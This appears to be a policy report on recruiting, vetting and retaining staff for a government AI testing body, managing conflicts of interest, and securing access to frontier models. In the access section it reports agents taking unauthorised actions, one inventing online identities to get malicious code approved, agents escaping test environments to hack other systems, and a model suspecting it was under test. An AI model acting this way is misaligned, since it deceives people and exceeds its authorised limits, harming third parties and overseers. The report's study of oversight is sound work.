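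In Britain, civil servants must generally win their posts on merit in a fair and open competition, but the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, can approve exceptions. It ran a pilot with AISI for urgent specialist posts. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) quotes Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology adviser, who credits the pilot with bringing in "world-class AI specialists". As a safeguard, the Commission publishes the exceptions it approves for more senior posts. It considers the pilot a success and has extended the approach to other organisations. This evidence is weaker than that from the American pilots because it comes from the two bodies that ran the pilot.

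The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tells applicants for non-technical jobs that its interviews follow civil service requirements but don't need answers in the STAR format (situation, task, action, result). Departments often expect this format, which insiders have practised but outsiders often haven't. Because AISI's approach works within the existing rules, other departments could probably copy it without seeking permission.

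### Shared lists of candidates

Agencies can also share the work of finding people. One agency, or OPM, advertises a job and assesses the applicants, and other agencies then hire from the same list. In the memo *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, OPM's director urged agencies to check these lists before advertising a job, and reported that they held 3,529 candidates in June 2026 (Kupor, 2026).

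Pooled hiring has had uneven results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, by a former White House budget official, credits the Biden administration with hiring roughly 5,000 people through a pooled effort with seven agencies. It also describes agencies that screened candidates a second or third time because they didn't trust another agency's assessment. Some managers never heard about the candidate list. Others asked for candidates and then hired slowly, and some candidates' eligibility ran out before they got an offer.

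Most of these failures come after the list is ready, when each agency goes back to its own interviews and timetable. The Federation's article proposes that agencies commit funded posts in advance, interview on the same days and make offers within 48 hours. Few agencies have tried all of this, but smaller trials suggest that it helps to have specialists from several agencies assess candidates. *CX hiring pilot*, a US government account of hiring for customer-experience jobs, describes a pool in which 44 people qualified, agencies selected half of them, and 17 had accepted by the time of writing.

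For an AI unit, shared lists are most useful for common skills. The example unit could use them to look for its eight tool-building engineers, but it is unlikely to find someone there who can judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work. An overseer also needs at least a few people who understand how models are trained, and it will have to search for them individually. Pahlka has argued that government can mostly avoid bidding for people who train models, but her reason is that it mainly needs people who can use them.

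### Nationality and security vetting

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Its non-technical staff must meet the normal civil service rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. In the United States, a 1976 executive order keeps most non-citizens out of the competitive service unless an agency can't find a qualified citizen. This excludes many researchers who work for American AI companies on visas.

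Visa sponsorship lets a government recruit more people from abroad, but it doesn't give them access to classified material. British vetting usually requires a period of recent residence in the country, because officials need records to check. The AI Security Institute tells applicants to expect to need at least two years of residence for Security Clearance and ten for Developed Vetting, the deeper check for the most sensitive work. A researcher who moves to London from San Francisco could start testing public models at once, but might wait years to work with classified material on weapons.

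Vetting is also slow for people who are eligible. Developed Vetting took departments 171 days on average, according to the National Audit Office. Models' cyber capabilities were doubling in less time than that, by AISI's estimate in early 2026.

A unit can limit the damage security vetting does to recruitment by deciding which posts need access to secrets and giving other recruits enough unclassified work. AISI already does part of this, since not all its posts require vetting. It would also help to start the checks as soon as a candidate accepts and let the person begin on open research while they continue. These proposals are sensible, but they have not been trialled in the way specialist assessment has.

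### American gains and losses since 2023

The Biden administration's executive order also began an "AI talent surge" across the federal government. Agencies hired around 250 people between October 2023 and October 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. The surge covered many uses of AI, so probably only a few of the recruits worked on overseeing developers.

The Trump administration then cut the workforce sharply. New federal employees usually serve a probationary year, during which an agency can dismiss them more easily. In February 2025 the administration told agencies to dismiss staff on probation, and about 25,000 people lost their jobs within weeks. Courts ordered agencies to reinstate some of them, and a federal judge later ruled that OPM had directed the dismissals unlawfully. The newest staff were most at risk, including those hired late in the talent surge.

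The administration also dismantled teams that had brought technologists into government. In January 2025 it renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and tied it to the Department of Government Efficiency, its cost-cutting programme. In March it closed 18F (Federal News Network, *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*, 2025).

Across the government, about 134,000 employees left in the first half of 2025 and about 66,000 joined, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. Agencies approved another 144,000 to leave by the end of the year under a deferred resignation programme. Almost 20,000 of those who left during the year were technology workers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026).

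In December 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, a program to recruit 1,000 mostly early-career technologists for two-year posts. OPM tests applicants centrally, and agencies choose from its lists. OPM director Scott Kupor hoped to fill the first group as early as the end of March 2026, but OPM only released its first two lists that month, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026). By May agencies had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by 17 November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

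In May, more people had been hired than had started work, which fits the 46-day average wait after acceptance. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained that onboarding took too long even for recruits Tech Force had found. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that agencies' HR staff were confused about which rules applied. In a LinkedIn post, Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval scheme for cloud services, blamed veterans' preference. The government then temporarily placed him on administrative leave.

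Tech Force has missed its target, but it recruited 500 people in eleven months, about twice as many as the talent surge recruited in a year. This shows that central testing can produce many recruits when OPM's director pushes agencies to use the lists. It is not yet clear how well the recruits work or how long they will stay. They replace only about 2.5 per cent of the technology workers the government lost in 2025, and many are much less experienced than the people who left.

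The cuts may have made recruitment harder, because candidates who saw the 2025 dismissals have reason to doubt that a government job is secure. *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Kupor and the transport secretary were urging students in Texas to consider federal careers as young people's interest declined. A new AI unit can't repair the government's reputation as an employer by itself, but multi-year funding and written contract terms would make the unit's promises more believable.

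### Permanent posts and fixed terms

Tech Force doesn't expect its recruits to stay in government. The US Digital Corps, an older programme, takes early-career technologists as two-year fellows and aims to move them into permanent jobs. Its 2024 intake was 70 fellows. Its largest class so far graduated in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*), but as of May the programme had not taken in a new class since President Trump returned to office.

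Fixed-term posts attract people who would never consider a career in the civil service. They also bring in recent knowledge, which matters because someone who left a frontier developer two years ago may not know how it trains models now. The drawback is that learning the job and preparing to leave take up a larger share of a short post. If a tester needs six months to become useful and spends the last two months handing over work and looking for a job, a two-year post yields 16 productive months (67 per cent of the total), while a five-year post yields 52 (87 per cent).

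Short terms also mean more frequent recruitment. If all 20 testers in the example unit served two years, the unit would have to replace ten of them every year. If they stayed five years, it would replace four. Each selection in the pilots took 46 hours of specialists' time, so the shorter terms would require about 276 more hours a year.

A secondment is a fixed-term loan of an employee, who keeps their job with their usual employer. It can be quick to arrange, and a university researcher on loan needn't give up an academic career. But the employer may want the person back, and the national laboratories can recall the experts they lend to CAISSI. Tech Force also borrows technology company managers, who may keep their deferred pay while they work for the government. Only three or four of these managers were joining in May 2026. Loans from companies that a unit oversees create conflicts of interest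 that loans from universities mostly avoid.

An AI overseer could sensibly employ permanent staff to maintain the tests, keep the records and deal with developers over many years, and fixed-term recruits for the newest technical skills. Staggering the terms would stop much of a team from leaving at once. The unit could also promise fellows a permanent post if they perform well, which would keep some of the people it has spent six months training.

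### Keeping technical staff

In fiscal year 2023, 33,802 federal employees quit within a year of starting, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That is nearly one in ten new hires if the government hired its usual 350,000 or so people. Many of those jobs have little in common with testing AI, but a testing unit with the same quit rate would waste the months spent hiring and training nearly one in ten of its new testers.

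The evidence for the measures recommended to retain technologists is much weaker than the evidence for specialist assessment. A typical example is a Federal Times opinion article in which Joel Meyer, a former Homeland Security official, argues that data scientists will stay if senior leaders support them and give them the data, tools and computing they need. This is plausible, but he was writing as an executive of a company that sells AI tools to government. He also observes that many people who served in government technology programmes in the 2010s returned in more senior posts in the 2020s, so a departure is not always a permanent loss.

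A technical career ladder lets people advance by doing harder research instead of managing others. AISI's two highest technical levels, which differ only in the allowance, seem to work this way. Without senior researchers who can judge whether someone deserves promotion, a ladder will reward long service.

Technical staff cannot do their work without computing resources. A researcher who waits weeks for permission to run an experiment will fall behind former colleagues at a company, and may leave while companies would still hire them. Besides computing, the AI Security Institute offers staff five days a year for learning and pays for conferences. Small units could reserve some computing for researchers' own ideas, so that urgent tests don't use all of it.

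Freedom to publish also matters to recruits, because researchers build careers on public work, and someone who spends three years on secret evaluations may have little to show the next employer. A unit can't promise to publish everything, since some findings would help attackers. But it could agree with each recruit, before they start, on how much of their time will go to publishable research, and set a deadline for deciding whether a paper can be published.

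Good managers may be the hardest of these to provide. Pahlka describes how government software teams must satisfy a federal security law that offers about 300 safeguards. A competent team should choose the relevant ones, but in practice it often has to implement all 300, which can add months or years. The officials above the team lack the knowledge to approve a shorter list, and they risk blame if something goes wrong. An AI tester in the same position would spend much of the week justifying decisions to people who can't assess them. A manager who has done similar work can accept a technical judgement, defend it to ministers, and take responsibility if it is wrong.

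## Managing conflicts of interest when staff move between companies and government

Most people who have trained or tested a frontier model did so at a company that makes them, and many who join a government unit will later go back. Writers on regulation call this movement the revolving door. A unit that refused to hire from developers would avoid some conflicts of interest but might know too little to challenge what the companies told it. In *Law Proofing the Future*, a sceptical account of technology regulation, Dickinson (2026) cites the problem that agencies without expertise turn to experts in the industry they regulate.

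### How a company job can influence an official

An official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it. If so, one would expect officials to be most lenient towards the firms that later hire them and similar firms that might have hired them, especially when those firms are recruiting. Economists call this a quid pro quo, even if nobody proposes a deal.

Officials may also share the industry's outlook because they used to work in it or because their friends still do. That would make them lenient even towards companies they never intend to join. In AI, this sympathy for industry could be narrower and favor a single company. A former Anthropic researcher might trust Anthropic's way of testing models and be harder on a rival that tests differently.

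The prospect of a job in industry can also make officials stricter. If companies hire former officials for their knowledge, a tester can show her skill to future employers by finding serious flaws. In that case, officials who leave for industry would have stricter enforcement records than those who stay, and more would leave when enforcement is intense. But officials might also come to favour complicated rules, since companies pay more for people who understand them.

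### Evidence from patents, securities and banking

The best evidence of favours to future employers comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where many patent examiners leave for better-paid jobs at the law firms that file applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about 1.02 million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to their future employers. They also granted 6.2 to 11 per cent more patents to other firms in the same postal district as the firm that hired them, where they might also have found work. Patents granted to future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that examiners were approving weaker inventions.

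Other explanations fit these results less well. The office assigns applications within each specialist group more or less at random, so examiners could not pick the easy ones from firms they liked. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old university, an area where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed did not show this pattern.

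*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) through 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. About 31 per cent left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher while in government. A lawyer whose new firm ranked at the 75th percentile for such work had won about 28 per cent more in damages than one whose new firm ranked at the median, and was somewhat more likely to have charged the chief executive personally.

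However, some outcomes were weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when they joined firms with many former SEC staff. The researchers also had no data on investigations that ended without charges, where a favour would be easiest to hide.

Evidence on bank regulators gives little support to the idea that officials trade leniency for industry jobs, though the tests are indirect. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected about 34,000 online CVs and found that more regulators left for the private sector when and where enforcement was intense. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, more should have left when and where enforcement was weak. They called this evidence "naïve to some extent", because totals for whole agencies can hide favours by individuals.

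In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), Shive and Forster report that in the quarter after a financial firm hired a former regulator as an executive, its firm-specific share-price volatility was lower by about 7.5 per cent of the average. Borrowing also fell, so the firms seem to have wanted help managing risk. Shive and Forster found little sign of lower fines or less enforcement in the two years before or after the hire, but they could see only the actions that regulators made public.

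The evidence on shared outlook is thinner. In a smaller sample of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and other SEC lawyers, though lawyers are used to changing sides. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on SEC staff inconclusive and turn to a different risk of capture. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) summarises their concern as cultural bias among the heads of the SEC's divisions, who have more influence over what the agency treats as a problem.

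The patent and SEC results probably differ because outsiders can see more of the SEC's work. A junior patent examiner decides mostly alone, and the supervisor's review is often a formality, so a favour carries little risk. A court case has a public result, and law firms want people who can win. AI testing includes both kinds of work. Breaking a model's safeguards is a visible achievement that makes a red-teamer more employable. Deciding that a weakness is minor, or that a further test can wait until after the launch, is more like granting a patent. A unit should therefore have a second person, with no ties to the developer, approve such decisions and record the reasons. This takes some staff time but should put off very few recruits.

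### What the safeguards cost

| Safeguard | What it reduces | What it misses | Cost in recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling shares (divestment) | Profit from a developer's success | Hope of a later job; shared outlook | People with large or unvested holdings |
| Stepping aside (recusal) | Influence over one company's case | Decisions that affect every developer | Few, but the unit loses some of their work |
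| Waiting period | Favours to the next employer; leaks of fresh secrets | Favours to companies the rule doesn't cover | People who plan to return to industry |
| Disclosure | Hidden interests | The interest itself | A few who value privacy |
| Rotation between companies | Attachment to one company | Attachment to the industry | Few, but the unit loses familiarity with each company |

Recusal can leave a unit short of testers when many recruits come from the same company. In the example unit, testing one model in all five areas takes 15 of the 20 testers. If eight testers had recently worked for the same developer and all stepped aside when it launched a model, only 12 would be left, too few for a full test. The unit could have at most five recent employees of any one developer and still fully test that developer's model, or fewer if they all worked in the same area.

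Rotation has a precedent in American banking, where federal and state supervisors take turns examining some banks. According to a Hoover Institution seminar summary, the economist Amit Seru used this fixed rotation to show how inconsistent supervision was, finding that federal supervisors gave the same banks noticeably worse ratings than state supervisors did. An AI unit could similarly change the lead tester for each developer every year or two and compare the findings. With only a handful of developers to test, it should probably keep one team member in place so the new lead doesn't have to start from scratch.

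#### Waiting periods

A waiting period limits what officials can do after they leave government, and the strictest version would be permanent. Sheila Bair, a former head of the US agency that insures bank deposits, called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they had regulated, according to PBS. A frontier AI tester may examine every leading developer within a year, so a similar ban would rule out most of the best jobs in the field for that tester.

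Actual limits are usually much weaker. For a year after Robert Khuzami, the former head of the SEC's enforcement division, joined a law firm, he could not appear before the commission on behalf of its clients, but he could still advise them behind the scenes, as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out.

*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) found that even these weaker limits affect behaviour. Some US restrictions begin only when an official's base salary passes a threshold. Payroll records covering 22 million federal employees show unusually many salaries just below it, mainly at agencies with broad regulatory powers. This suggests that some officials forgo a pay rise to protect their job prospects. *Sorting for K Street* (Wirsching) found the same pattern among congressional staff, who face a one-year ban on lobbying their former employers if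 they earn at least 75 per cent of a member's salary.

A salary threshold would work especially badly for AISI. An allowance makes up nearly half of its best-paid researchers' pay, so a threshold that counts only base pay could miss the people developers most want to hire. A restriction based on which companies' models someone has tested would work better.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also estimated that tightening the limits would reduce the supply of people willing to work for the government by only about 0.14 per cent, according to a summary by Drexel LeBow, a business school. Removing them all would increase supply by 0.07 per cent and leniency by almost 3 per cent. These figures suggest that strict limits reduce leniency while deterring few recruits. But the estimates cover the federal workforce in general, and few federal employees could earn a million dollars a year elsewhere. A year's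 wait would cost an AI tester far more than it would cost a typical official, and skills go out of date faster in AI than in banking.

The government could pay departing staff during the waiting period. At a salary of £145,000 a year, a six-month wait would cost £72,500 per person. If the 20 testers each served two years, ten would leave each year, costing £725,000, or about 4 per cent of the example unit's £19 million budget. After six months, much of what they knew about unreleased models would also be out of date.

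The unit need not apply the waiting period to everyone. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, use a theoretical model to show that a conditional restriction wastes less talent than a complete ban, because skilled officials can still take some industry jobs. They also point out that officials may accept lower government pay because they expect a well-paid job afterwards. A unit that bars officials from those jobs may therefore have to raise salaries, which AISI can hardly afford. A sensible rule for an AI unit would make testers wait only before joining a company they had examined in the past year, and let them move at once to any other company, a university or a non-profit.

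### A candidate with unvested shares

Suppose a frontier developer grants an American researcher $1.2 million in shares, which vest in 12 equal quarterly instalments. After one year, when $400,000 worth has vested, a government testing unit offers her a two-year post at $197,200 a year, the usual federal cap.

If she resigns from the developer, she normally loses the remaining $800,000, about twice what the government will pay her over the two years. She can sell the shares she already owns, which would leave her with no financial stake in the company, though she might still want her old job back.

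If she takes unpaid leave instead, the shares may continue to vest. US law bars federal employees from taking outside pay for their government work, but the Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) concludes that shares granted earlier, under a company's ordinary pay policy, are a reward for past work and can keep vesting. A new grant during her government service could break the law, and so could a discretionary grant made around the time the company nominated her for the post.

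She would then receive about two-thirds of her income over the two years from a company her unit oversees. At the start, a 10 per cent fall in the company's share price would cost her $80,000, about five months' government salary. A separate law requires her to step aside from matters in which she has a financial interest. That would certainly cover tests of the company's models. It might also cover advice on a rule for all developers and tests of a rival's models, since a finding that delayed the rival could raise the value of her shares. With so few competitors in the market, stepping aside from all these matters could leave her with very little to do.

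The government could compensate recruits for the unvested shares they forfeit when they leave an AI developer, but compensating ten people who each lost $800,000 would cost $8 million, most of the US testing body's $10 million yearly budget. It would be cheaper for the government if the developer let all of a recruit's shares vest early, so that she could sell them before she starts. The Justice Department has allowed this where the company had made similar agreements with other departing employees. It has rightly been wary of payments that a company can grant or refuse at will, because a developer could use them to choose which of its staff go to work for its overseer. Developers should therefore make early vesting a standing policy for anyone who leaves for public service.

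### Ian Hogarth's Anthropic stake

Britain faced this problem as soon as it set up its testing body. Its chair from June 2023, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of Anthropic. DSIT, the department then responsible for AISI, published the terms he agreed to in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025). He sold his shares in Anthropic and in two smaller AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, another AI company, although the department did not require it. He kept a holding in Stability AI but arranged to make no personal gain from it.

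The sale price was fixed at the shares' value on the date he became chair. Otherwise, he could have profited from anything that raised Anthropic's value before the sale went through, including his own decisions. Other governments could use the same rule for holdings that take months to sell, as shares in private companies often do.

Hogarth has said that selling his Anthropic shares cost him $10 million or more, according to the Greek news report *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια* (Kornaraki, 2026). He told The New York Times that with a mortgage to pay, it "wasn't a trivial decision at all". Anthropic grew so fast that about $90,000 of shares in early 2023 could have become $10 million by May 2026. Rules that exempt small holdings can therefore allow a serious conflict of interest if the company is growing this fast.

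After selling, Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, and agreed to step aside from its decisions about companies within AISI's scope. He also promised not to share confidential information with outside interests. These promises are harder for an outsider to check than a sale, but publishing them at least lets MPs and journalists ask about them.

The rules for a unit's chair also don't cover the politicians and advisers around it. Rishi Sunak, who appointed Hogarth, later became an adviser to Anthropic, Kornaraki reports. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. The responsible department had reviewed the arrangement and agreed that he would recuse himself where conflicts arose.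 The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee still called it "a clear conflict of interest", and he gave up the ARIA post after five days, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

### Tech Force staff on leave from companies

The US government planned to take more than 100 managers from partner companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, for its Tech Force, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) reports that these managers keep their unvested shares, do not have to sell shares they already own, and can return to their old jobs.

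This makes recruitment easier, since a manager in the same position as the researcher above keeps the full $800,000. Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, which runs the programme, told Fortune (2026) that guardrails would include limits on which posts people from companies could hold. But Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that advising the government on AI while holding AI shares would have been "a no-go" in his time.

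Painter's objection is weaker for a manager rebuilding a benefits website than for one judging frontier models. The Justice Department's reasoning also depends on that difference. Its lawyers assumed that recruits would work on separate technology projects, would not make policy, and would come from large listed companies with varied businesses. They did not consider shares in start-ups. A tester at the Commerce Department's testing body who held shares in a frontier developer would fit those assumptions poorly, because the job is to make judgements that could affect the developer's value.

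Tech Force's younger recruits, most of whom are not on leave from a company, may also have a conflict of interest. Partner companies help create routes into the private sector for people who finish the programme, according to OPM. These recruits know from the start which firms may hire them next, much as patent examiners do. An AI overseer that took on Tech Force graduates could reduce the risk by keeping them off decisions about the partner companies. But those companies include OpenAI and xAI, so the overseer would lose the graduates' help with some of its most important work. It might do better to recruit its testers directly and use Tech Force for jobs such as running its computer systems, with no access to test results.

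## Securing access to models, documents and company staff

Even testers with the right skills and no shares in any AI company can learn only what the developer lets them see. Suppose a developer announces that its model refuses 99 per cent of requests for help making weapons. Outsiders can send the model some requests and count the refusals. But they can't tell which requests the developer counted, how many other tests it ran but didn't report, or whether it had trained the model on the test questions. To check the claim, they would have to repeat the test on the same version of the model and read the records behind the figure.

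A legal right to those records achieves little unless someone can interpret them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could demand documents from Bernard Madoff, a fund manager who paid clients supposed profits out of other clients' deposits. Between 1992 and 2008, SEC staff examined his business three times and investigated it twice but missed the fraud, according to a 2009 report by the agency's inspector general. Examiners once drafted a letter asking an outside body for data on Madoff's trades, which could have shown that he wasn't making any. They never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review.

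An AI overseer with strong powers but few experts would face the same temptation. It would probably not ask for a training log, which records how a model changed as it learned, if nobody on its staff could read one.

### What each level of access can establish

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, proposes that developers, evaluators and policymakers use the same three terms for access to a model. In common usage, black-box testers see only the model's answers, while white-box testers can examine its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as access to a version without some of the safeguards.

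These terms cover only the model. An overseer also needs to see the company's records and talk to the people who made them, so the table covers all three, ordered roughly by how much access a company has to give.

| Access | What an overseer can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Whether the safeguards withstand attack in ordinary use | Everything before the release |
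| Model before release | Whether it has faults the developer should fix first | How much danger the safeguards are holding back |
| Reduced safeguards | What the model itself can do | What the developer's own tests found |
| Internal documents | Whether public claims match the company's records | What nobody wrote down |
| Training information | Whether good results come from practice on similar tests | How confident the staff really are |
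| Interviews | Who disagreed, and why the company decided as it did | What staff don't know or won't discuss |
| On-site presence | Whether daily practice matches the documents | Work at other sites, and deliberate concealment |

Early access is useful only if it leaves time to act on the results. In the example unit, a full test takes three weeks. If access began 30 days before launch, the developer would have nine days to fix what the testers found, but with only two weeks the test would still be running on launch day. The testers also need to know that they have the version customers will get. A developer could give them a digital fingerprint of the model file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and confirm at launch that the released file has the same fingerprint.

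Testing with reduced safeguards shows what a model can do without its filters. This matters because an attacker who steals the model or gets around the filters is limited only by the model itself. In July 2026 AISI tested agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access and with the companies' filters for cyber misuse switched off. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the agents took 19 actions AISI had not authorised, in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project by inventing online identities and trying to persuade a maintainer to approve the code.

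AISI probably wouldn't have seen this by testing the public product. But the results don't show how often ordinary customers would see such behaviour, because they use the models with the filters on. The tests also put other people's systems at risk, so a unit that asks for this kind of access needs its own secure test networks.

Internal documents can show what a company left out of its public account. Anthropic volunteered that Mythos Preview often suspected it was being tested, but a less open developer could have withheld a similar result. The most useful records are often routine ones, such as the full list of tests a company ran, including those it stopped early or repeated after a bad result.

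Information about a model's training helps an overseer decide how far to trust a good test result. A model may never lie in a thousand test conversations, but that is much less encouraging if the developer trained it on conversations just like them, since it may behave differently elsewhere. Knowing how much computing power the next training run will use also gives officials a few months' notice of a more capable model.

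Interviews let an overseer hear from people who disagreed with a decision. MPs showed how this might work in October 2026. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told MPs why they had left over safety concerns, and the MPs immediately put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. But a public hearing is a poor place for technical detail, and former employees know only what the company was doing before they left. An overseer would learn more by interviewing current staff in private, with a technical colleague present to ask follow-up questions.

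Officials who work on site can notice problems they would not have thought to ask about. They can also oversee models that a company uses internally for weeks before announcing them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Every extra form of access gives a thief or a foreign spy another way in. RUSI recommends managing that risk without letting it block tests that matter for safety. Testing on the developer's own computers avoids moving the model, but the developer can see the testers' questions and could train its next model to answer them well. A sealed computer that neither side can read alone would be better for the most sensitive tests, though it takes longer to set up.

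### Access rights in December 2026

| Access | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before release | By agreement | By agreement, up to 30 days before | Disputed |
| Reduced safeguards | By agreement | By agreement | Commission can demand technical access |
| Internal documents | What companies choose to share | What companies choose to share | Commission can demand them |
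| Training information | None | No general duty to share it | Developers must record it and supply it on request |
| Interviews and on-site presence | By invitation | By invitation | No specific power in the 2024 Act |

#### Britain

AISI depends on voluntary agreements for access. eWeek reports that in July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI was getting early access to the main new models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers do not tell AISI how they train those models.

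The events of September 2026 showed how easily this access can stop. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request to hold back new models came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing models with partners, and that it could ask this "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

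When the White House reversed course in October, it again allowed developers to share their models with AISI but did not require them to. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as giving developers "greater latitude to cooperate".

#### The United States

President Trump's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, laws that restrict what may go to foreign countries and people, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

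Other companies could judge for themselves what refusing a request might lead to. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 when the government asked it to. In July CNBC reported that the administration was also deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice the developers had previously made. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Lawfare, a US legal publication, argued in October that the result is a licensing system in practice.

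Export controls let officials stop a model from reaching foreigners, which in June was enough to take one off the market altogether. But they don't entitle the Commerce Department's testers to read the developer's test records or ask an engineer what went wrong. A developer that fears another ban may well hand over the records anyway, but outsiders can't know what it shared.

The US government once had a more direct way to get information about training. President Biden's October 2023 order required companies to tell the Commerce Department about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Straits Times reports that in October 2026 his AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This restores a small part of the information officials used to get.

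#### The European Union

The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, is the only law of the three that gives an overseer explicit rights to information about frontier models. Developers must keep technical documents on each general-purpose model, including details of its training method, data and computing power, and give them to the EU AI Office on request. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can demand the technical access this requires, including to source code.

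Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict a model's sale or withdraw the model from the EU market. The right to appoint outside experts is especially useful to an evaluation unit that had 36 staff when these powers took effect, provided those staff can judge the experts' work.

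The Act has two weaknesses as a source of access. Its part on general-purpose models contains no specific right to interview staff or inspect offices, although the EU's Digital Services Act gives the Commission both for large online platforms. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on the market. This exemption may soon affect enforcement. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the exemption puts such tests outside the Act.

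If those lawyers are right, the EU could demand a great deal of information about a model on sale but much less about one still in the laboratory. AISI often sees a model earlier, even though it has no powers.

### Proposals for a British access law

The Labour government that took office in 2024 agreed with a committee of MPs that AI needed its own legislation, and planned binding rules for the most powerful models and a legal basis for AISI, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) noted that the government had not passed the law by July 2025, and proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI that would work from broad principles.

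Pressure grew after OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the Commons science committee asked the AI minister whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. Ten days later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

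That July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group on data and AI, had already argued for a regulator. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises its report. The Institute praised AISI's technical skill but found it disconnected from regulatory action, so Britain could identify a risk without acting to prevent it. The proposed regulator could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for releasing them, and intervene when it found harm.

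The most detailed proposals are in *Guardrails for growth*, the November 2026 report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and half of them concern information. Britain lacks:

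- statutory powers for model access
- independent verification of safety claims
- a requirement for safety evidence before release
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- enough protection for whistleblowers

The other five concern what government does with the information. Britain has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable. It has too few controls on how companies train, contain and use models internally, and no power to restrict or halt a release. The committee also found too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights, and too little liability when something goes wrong.

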